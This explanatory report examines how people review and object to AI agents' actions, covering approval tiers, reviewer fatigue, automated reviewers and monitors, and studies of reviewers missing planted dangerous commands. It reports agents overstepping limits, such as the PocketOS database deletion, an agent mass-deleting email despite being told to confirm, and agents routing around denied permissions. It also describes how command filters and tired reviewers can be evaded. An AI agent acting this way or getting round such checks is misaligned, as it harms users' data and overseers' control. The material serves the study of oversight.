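# How human reviewers object to AI agent actions, and how rank and staff turnover affect whether they do

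## What human reviewers of AI agents do, and what an objection is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. A chatbot can draft a refund email for a person to send, but an agent with access to the mail server and the payment system can send the email and pay the refund. Organisations that deploy agents generally want a reviewer, meaning someone who can approve, check or stop those actions, whatever their job title. This arrangement is usually called human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

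Most of the evidence on agents in everyday use comes from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from traffic on the company's own systems in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, the company could not see its customers' wider systems, and agents have changed a good deal since.

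### Points of review

A reviewer can meet an agent's action before it happens, while it is under way, or once it is over.

When approval is required, the software waits for a reviewer's decision before it takes an action, such as running a command that would delete a folder. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a cycle in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, then resumes according to the answer. An objection at this point leaves nothing to undo, because the action hasn't happened yet. The drawback is a stream of requests, and reviewers who answer many of them give less attention to each (approval fatigue). Under live supervision, the agent works without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. When checking afterwards, the reviewer reads what the agent has done, such as changed code, a log of commands or sent messages,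 and undoes what they object to where that is still possible.

People switch between these methods as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be right, but many interruptions are not objections. In 17% of them, for instance, the agent was slow, hanging or excessive.

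Interviews are less reassuring. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never looked at its reasoning while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the result afterwards. The two accounts can be reconciled because the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little to supervise, and the developers tended to hand over small tasks. Live supervision would matter more in the longest 0.1% of turns, which ran past 45 minutes.

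How much of this work a person does is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and argues that developers can set an agent's level independently of its capability. In a workplace, the reviewer is often not the person who sets the level.

### Who the reviewers are

Many reviewers are users supervising their own agent, such as a developer with a coding agent or an analyst who has delegated a spreadsheet. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a user both wants the task finished and has to judge whether each step is safe. Rank affects this user only indirectly. They can reject a step without persuading anyone, and the time lost is their own. But people above the user usually set the deadline and may also choose the tool. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another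 team had set up the agent and had probably chosen the model as well. Turnover matters because what the user has learned about working with the agent is private. Another developer kept a file of standing instructions for the agent, revised it constantly and considered it the most important asset in the work. A successor would inherit the file but probably wouldn't know which failures had led to each line.

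An employee who works through a review queue, by contrast, handles requests from agents that other people configured, for tasks that other people want done, and is often junior to all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework of recommendations for agents that work across organisations, proposes a cap on each reviewer's load and says that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent or roll back its actions. There is little direct evidence on how queue reviewers of agents behave.

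The nearest evidence on rank is indirect, because it concerns software that supports or makes decisions at work rather than agents that use tools. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent*. A banker described having to explain loan refusals to customers when the system had made the decision. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually followed the software's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to justify it to the team. Even a director, then, found that only departures from the recommendation needed defending. Lee and colleagues describe the general pattern as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, in which workers answer for outcomes they did not control. A reviewer who can approve the requests in a queue but has no real freedom to refuse them would be in much the same position. When such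 reviewers leave, requests keep arriving, and their replacements do not know which earlier ones went wrong.

Specialists who investigate alerts mostly work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. Software flags unusual activity, which may now include an agent opening files it has no reason to open, and the specialist works out whether it matters. They have expertise and sometimes stop authority, the recognised right to halt an agent without first getting permission. Their difficulty with rank is likely to come from outside their own department, because the agent belongs to another department, whose head may be senior to them and may want it running.

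Turnover is better documented for this group than for the others, though the surveys cover security work in general and contain little about agents. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common tenure was three to five years, and 62% of respondents thought their organisation did too little to retain talent. In the 2026 edition, 59% of leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and retention, compared with about a third of practitioners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. An older survey of 160 analysts and managers, Cyentia Institute and Respond Software's *Voice of the Analyst Study* (2018), linked burnout and departures to jobs that consist mostly of watching queues. The analysts who spent the most time monitoring were also the least likely to catch intruders. Junior staff may be assigned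 the most monitoring, so the survey doesn't establish that monitoring makes analysts worse at catching intruders.

### Objection, escalation, override and authority gradient

This invented example illustrates all four terms. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent prepares a transfer of £48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed the day before, and the request goes into a clerk's queue.

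The clerk's note, "do not pay, new account not confirmed", is an objection, a reviewer's stated judgement that an agent's action should not happen, should stop or should be undone. The clerk cannot check the account and sends the case to the fraud team. This is escalation, which means passing an objection or doubt to someone with more authority or expertise. A fraud officer then rejects the transfer. The rejection is an override, a decision that departs from what the automated system proposed. Suppose instead that the clerk is in the second week of the job, and the finance director, who brought in the agent, wants the queue empty by Friday. The clerk has the same doubt but approves the payment. This is an example of the effect of an authority gradient, a difference in rank or standing that makes the junior person less likely to challenge the senior one.

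Objections and overrides don't always occur together. A clerk who quietly corrects the account number has overridden the agent without objecting, and nobody else learns that anything was wrong. If the clerk objects but a manager dismisses the objection and pays, the agent has not been overridden. A low override rate can therefore result from either a good agent or staff who don't speak up.

### The four steps between a harmful action and a halt

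Human review stops a harmful action only if the action reaches a person (R), the person notices the problem (N), the person says so (S), and someone acts in time (A). The probability that all four happen is

P(stopped) = P(R) × P(N | R) × P(S | R, N) × P(A | R, N, S)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of one step among the cases that got through the steps before it. With invented values, 1,000 harmful actions would fare like this:

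| Step | Probability | Actions still on course for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The action reaches a person | 0.9 | 900 |
| The person notices the problem | 0.7 | 630 |
| The person says so | 0.6 | 378 |
| Someone acts in time | 0.8 | 302 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.30, so about 70% of the harmful actions go through, even though no single step looks disastrous. Sending every action to a person would raise the result only to 0.34. Increasing the third factor from 0.6 to 0.9, so that people nearly always speak up when they notice something, would raise the result to 0.45.

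The 0.6 in the formula is the share of *noticed* problems that reviewers raise. It can't automatically be combined with a figure from another setting, because problems that are easy to notice may also be easy to mention. Where a reviewer can press "reject" alone, one click both raises the objection and acts on it. The formula also ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on the second and third steps while making the agent useless.

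Two incidents from 2026 show how human oversight can fail before and after a person objects. On April 24 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. By the founder's account, in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was on a routine task in a test environment and deleted the data with one call to the hosting provider, Railway, whose interface did not require confirmation. No one had a chance to object. Customers lost reservations, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, though Railway later recovered the data. Two months earlier Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had watched an agent mass-delete her email. As Krebs on Security (2026) recounts, she had told it to confirm before acting, saw at once what was happening and ordered it to stop. Despite her seniority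 and expertise, she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The second step has been measured most directly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers traced 71 cases in which the code had such a defect. Participants did some further checking in 65 cases, but the checking addressed a relevant risk in only 40. It produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and the participant recognised what the evidence meant in 30, of which 26 ended in a fix. Two more defects were fixed by other routes, for a total of 28 of 71, or 39%.

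Participants in that experiment had full power to correct every defect and no colleague to contradict, so the 39% reflects only whether they noticed and repaired the defects. They fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so the chance of noticing depends as much on the action as on the reviewer.

### Tools that recommend and agents that act

Much of the research on how people check automated systems concerns tools that only recommend, such as software that flags a suspicious area on a scan and leaves the decision to a doctor. With these tools, usually nothing happens until the person acts, whereas an agent under live supervision proceeds unless the person stops it. Of the three points of review, approval before an action is the most similar to using a recommending tool, because the agent waits. Findings on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output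 when other available information shows it is wrong, therefore probably apply best to this kind of review.

Speed and volume are two reasons to expect them to transfer less well elsewhere. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, barely enough time to open and read an alert. A reviewer of a risk score has one output to judge, but Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent's user as facing plans, tool choices and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The company's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

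Some effects are also permanent. In Anthropic's sample, about 8,000 calls (0.8%) looked irreversible. But how long a reviewer has to object depends partly on engineering. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave agents the same 48-hour undo window that people already had in its dashboard, so a reviewer who objected a day late could still save a database.

The more steps a task has, the more likely it is to include a harmful one. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, independently of the rest. A person checking single recommendations would see one harmful item in 200 on average, while a person checking a finished 200-step task would face a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) that at least one is somewhere in the log. Real steps are not independent, and the harm may come from their combination. For example, copying a customer list to a temporary folder is harmless until a later step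 makes the folder public. Corrections also create more review work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one fault, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

This suggests that detection rates for tools that make recommendations overstate how often reviewers catch problems when supervising agents live, though nobody has measured by how much. The third step, whether a junior employee tells a senior one that something is wrong, should change less. It depends mainly on the two people and the organisation around them, so evidence from aviation and medicine is still useful. However, an agent can leave the employee no time to hesitate before speaking up.

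## Choosing which agent actions a person reviews

A reviewer can object only to actions they see, so someone has to decide in advance which actions to send them. Because agents take far more actions than people can read with care, deployers usually sort actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it.

### Three tiers

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes a typical scheme in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, its guidance for customers who build agents. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely. Medium-risk actions also run, but the software reports them to an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. In the invented company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers, reading an invoice would run freely, updating a supplier's phone number would run but be reported, and a £48,000 transfer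 would wait for approval.

AWS advises customers to write the tiers as rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. An automated filter blocks actions that plainly break policy, which should leave people with the ambiguous cases. Each request to a reviewer should describe the action, explain the agent's reasoning, assess the impact and list what the agent has done so far. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest products offer only "allow" or "deny", while others let the reviewer attach comments or changes, so an objection can include a reason.

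The middle tier is the weakest of the three. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the user gets a notification and a brief window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel the action before it becomes final. That helps someone who is already looking at the screen. If the reviewer is at lunch, the action in effect goes through without review, and the reviewer finds out afterward.

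OpenAI used different tiers for Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by severity and by how easily they could be reversed. The agent asked for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, including email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This mode required live supervision, but it could only establish that the user was present. In the strictest tier, Operator refused tasks outright, such as bank transactions and buying stocks, so the user had nothing to approve.

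OpenAI first ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical prompts and found 13 mistakes. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With safeguards on, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks. For Operator's successor, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91% overall, which the company considers an underestimate, 100% for financial transactions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These rates don't measure whether users caught the mistakes when the agent asked.

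Operator relied on the model to recognise when it should ask. A gateway rule doesn't, but it still has to identify dangerous actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. An agent blocked from using the standard delete command can still delete the same file with a line of Python, and a harmless-looking build command can run a hidden script that reads the user's login keys. A person who sees only the command may miss these effects too.

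### Reversibility and its limits

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) bases the degree of automation on five properties of an action: the severity of the harm, whether the action can be reversed, the time available compared with the time a competent person needs, whether there is an independent check, and an attacker's ability to influence the inputs. It ranks reversibility first, because an error that can be undone does limited damage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies similar reasoning to twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating further agents. On that scale, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The comparison suggests that a human click does not by itself make an action safe, although even a read-only agent can be risky if the data is sensitive.

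Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved damage nobody could fully repair. People are probably more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so the share of all mistakes that cause such damage may well be lower.

Deployers can also engineer a system so that an action falls into a different tier. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users had to respond less. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Where staging is possible, it is probably more useful than another approval prompt, but it doesn't help once an email has been sent or a password has leaked.

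A harder problem is that tiers classify one action at a time. Suppose the payments company treats a change to a supplier's bank details as medium-risk, because a clerk can change them back, and lets payments below £10,000 to existing suppliers run freely. Each rule is reasonable alone, but a fraudster who gets the agent to change the details and then make a payment could receive £9,000 without anyone having to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The company could require approval for the first payment after any change of bank details, but it has to anticipate that combination.

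Letting users write the permission rules may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote their own rules with others who approved actions as they came up. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach, though only 16 people were in that group. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The difference in approval rates suggests that people who set the boundaries are not necessarily strict reviewers of actions that cross them. It doesn't establish that writing rules made them careless, because they saw only the actions their own rules had sent to them.

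### Why reviewing more can catch less

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow when agents produce more work. At a hypothetical company, four reviewers each have six hours a day for reviewing, or 1,440 minutes in total. The company's agents take several thousand actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The company can send its reviewers either the 480 actions that look riskiest or the top 1,000.

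| | Narrow queue | Wide queue |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to reviewers | 480 | 1,000 |
| Minutes per action | 3 | 1.44 |
| Harmful actions in the queue | 14 | 18 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 50% | 30% |
| Harmful actions caught | 7 | 5.4 |

The wide queue contains four more harmful actions, but the reviewers catch 1.6 fewer. This result depends entirely on how far the detection rate falls. Reviewers with the wide queue would need to catch 39% of its harmful actions (7 ÷ 18) to match the number caught in the narrow queue, and they might catch more than that if a minute were enough to judge most actions. A company would have to measure the detection rate for its own queue.

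Spending three minutes on each of the 1,000 actions would take 3,000 minutes, the work of just over eight reviewers. At the 50% rate, they would catch nine harmful actions a day, two more than the original four reviewers. The original four could also catch nine if better sorting put 18 harmful actions among the 480 they review. If one of the four leaves, the other three have 2.25 minutes for each of the 480 actions, unless someone shortens the queue to 360. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a cap on each reviewer's load, which would force someone to shorten the queue. Without a cap, the reviewers would probably just read faster.

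Approval fatigue adds to the problem, because attention may decline even when the minutes are available. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run, and the rest go to one reviewer, whose reliability falls as the reviews accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% up to the 25th action, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer tires sooner. Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions and looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

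| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two-thirds. But Turan simulated the fatigue rather than observing people, so the result follows from the assumed curve, as the paper acknowledges. The curve also ignores rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Turan chose difficult actions and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, far more than a normal queue would contain. The percentages are therefore no guide to staffing. The direction of the effect is more credible. In a later Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands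 as sessions went on.

The same model shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. When capacity was 25 and the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who placed 50 harmless actions before a malicious one had a 40% chance of getting it approved. When the guard sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Sending harmless actions to reviewers can therefore make an attack easier even on a quiet day.

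Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 as safe and the "cautious" one marked 45. Real managers presumably differ too, and whoever sets the threshold for review decides which actions reviewers get a chance to object to.

### When people switch the prompts off

Requiring approval for too many actions can also lead users to bypass the prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe this among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. Others wrote rules that allowed any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses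 permission checks, and 43% of active command-line users had written rules about as broad as the "python" one.

Users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them. Anthropic thinks many were clicking by reflex, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners' permission decisions, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people were reviewing carefully, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. A more useful figure is the 39% of Claude's plans that users rejected. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem readier to disagree with a plan, which states what the agent is trying to do, than with a single command, which often doesn't. Deployers might get more objections by asking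 about fewer, larger decisions.

### Automated review before human review

Both companies now offer a mode in which an AI system first decides whether to allow an action. In OpenAI's version, a separate agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the coding agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer route. The other three reached the user, who would have had to review all 720 under manual approval.

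A user can read three requests properly, but never sees a harmful action that the reviewing agent wrongly approves. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewing agent denied 90% of the actions in which the coding agent had gone too far in pursuing its task. If that rate held in real use, about one in ten such actions would go through however attentive the user was. Actions inside the sandbox also don't go to the reviewing agent, and testers found ways to mislead it.

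Denying a permission also blocks one action but leaves the agent's goal in place. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a permission. This is useful if the person refused because one command was risky. But if they objected to the whole purpose of the action, the agent's next attempt may look like overreach, and they have to object again.

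Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work or habits may explain part of the gap. The comparison favours a product Anthropic sells, but unlike approval rates, it measures harm.

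OpenAI also uses an AI monitor to check its own staff's coding agents, but only after they finish working. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports the figures the company published in March. The monitor reads each session, including the agent's tool use and reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, or around ten per working day, and many of these came from the company's deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest level. Reading even ten million sessions for one minute each would have taken about 250 people working the six-hour reviewing day of the invented case. But a person who objects to something in an alert can only ask for it to be undone, and a deletion like the one at PocketOS would have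 finished long before the alert.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others. This is encouraging but a weak test, because employees are likely to notice the most visible misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to flag. The comparison also leaves out anything that both missed. Even if employees had reported 30 cases, and those were a random sample of all misbehaviour, a perfect score would be statistically compatible with a monitor that misses up to about 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. Its monitor also scored perfectly on a separate test with agents that tried to sabotage code, but the company said that test was easier in several respects than real use.

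### Do experienced users supervise better?

Individual users have also moved away from approving every step. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, more experienced users were more likely both to approve actions automatically and to interrupt the agent. The company suggests that these users have better instincts about when to step in. The reasons for interrupting offer some support for this. The most common (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and a user who corrects an agent mid-task must have been following at least part of its work.

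The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Four extra interruptions per 100 turns is a small increase compared with a doubling of automatic approval, and it may not reflect closer attention. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users were also unusually active and may have worked differently from the start. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day.

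The number of interruptions is a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean worse oversight. The February data show a change in the style of supervision, but to tell whether supervision improved, we would also need the share of harmful actions that each kind of user stops, which the data don't include. One reason to doubt that it improved is that developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues they rarely watched an agent live.

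The change may also suit programming better than other work. Developers can run code to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version. Checking a legal filing or a loan decision takes much the same expertise as producing it. An employee assigned a queue of actions to review also can't choose to supervise another way.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. That seems right for reversible work, given what happens to reviewers who face too many requests. But people can only usefully intervene in an irreversible action before it happens. Anthropic makes this exception in its advice on auto mode, recommending that users still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

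## Why reviewers approve actions they should stop

Anthropic advises that people should still review high-stakes changes, which assumes that a person who sees a dangerous action will usually stop it. The company's own experiment casts doubt on this, at least for reviewers who answer one prompt after another.

### The planted-command experiment

For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed. In a seeded test like this one, reviewers see a known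 bad action, which has no real effect, among real review items.

Testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that decides whether an action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
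| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5%, or six commands, of those it missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. If so, adding a human reviewer helps less than the reviewer's own catch rate implies.

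Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a 50th prompt, part of the decline reflects that difference between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers early in a session already approved about five in six dangerous commands.

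The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work. A tester loses nothing by approving a destructive command in a disposable environment, and someone paid to complete a session has a reason to keep going. Developers protecting their own code may well check more carefully. So may people who still answer every prompt, since users of recent versions generally have to choose manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch it. Each tester saw only one planted item, so the results can't show which testers are reliably good at catching them.

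Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. If testers rejected safe commands at that rate, their 5% rejection rate for dangerous commands late in a session would mean they hardly distinguished the two.

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it was arguing for its own product. It was more cautious in an earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026. In that account, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in employees' real sessions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, but the later experiment raises doubts about how many people do this.

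### Evidence from real sessions

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, so general deference to the agent is unlikely to explain the low rejection rate for prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found a similar divide in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review wouldn't reveal a command that reads a password file, for example, because the command leaves no trace in the finished code.

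In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness alone evidently isn't enough to make people careful, but we can't conclude from this that it makes them less careful. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions (6.3% with manual approval, 2.4% with auto mode) is harder to interpret than the experiment. The sessions came only from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. The grading model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages are the shares of sessions with unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, which is comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

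Both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they may not show which mode is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto-mode sessions, that 50 of each involved serious harm, and that the safety systems flagged all of these. If they flagged 794 manual sessions and 2,083 auto-mode sessions in total, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen because auto-mode sessions tend to run longer and so have more chances to be flagged. The bias could also run the other way, in which case auto mode would be even safer than it looks.

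If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, a harmful action that the classifier allowed may also get a low severity rating. "Manual" sessions may also involve less human review than the name implies, because many users had written rules that let commands run without an approval prompt. To isolate the mode's effect, Anthropic would have to assign it at random instead of letting users choose, and have people who didn't know the mode grade a sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

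### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Mitchell and colleagues list automation bias, complacency and anchoring among the tendencies that hinder people who supervise agents. All three can lead a reviewer to wrongly approve the same action, but they arise at different points in the review.

A clerk who reviews an agent's payments to suppliers can approve a wrong one because of automation bias, complacency or anchoring. Suppose the agent reports that it has confirmed a supplier's new bank account, but an email in the clerk's inbox shows that the supplier hasn't changed banks. A clerk who reads the email and still goes with the agent is showing automation bias. A complacent clerk never opens the email, because the last 200 payments were correct and checking has come to seem pointless. Anchoring can mislead even a clerk who checks. If the agent proposes £48,000 and the clerk adds up the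 invoices and gets £45,500, the clerk may assume the difference is delivery charges. If the clerk had done the sum before seeing the agent's figure, they would probably have questioned the payment.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias both result from how people allocate attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. On this view, reviewers with several tasks give less attention to the one that rarely goes wrong. Approval fatigue instead depends on the number of requests, and would set in even if the agent had a poor record. The planted-command experiment can't separate fatigue from complacency, because a tester who has answered 50 prompts has usually also seen 50 harmless commands.

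The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to isolating complacency. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the supplied checks had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to relax them, though 11 cases from six people is thin evidence. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, and a reviewer that confident has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

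An agent can also direct a reviewer's attention without saying anything false. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) observed people supervising an agent that used websites, some with manipulative designs such as hidden terms. They focused on the path the agent had chosen and were less aware of the rest of the page. Even so, in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, so their narrower focus didn't cancel the benefit of having both a person and an agent look at the page.

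### Trials in which doctors saw wrong advice

Better-controlled evidence comes from medicine, though it is indirect because the AI only recommends. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of whether doctors follow wrong suggestions from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results for 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers gave 22 of the doctors unaltered suggestions and gave the other 22 suggestions with errors inserted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

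The doctors given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given suggestions with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, and the second 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the difference in the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may be even larger.

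The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also didn't compare trained with untrained doctors. The training may have helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect doctors from flawed advice.

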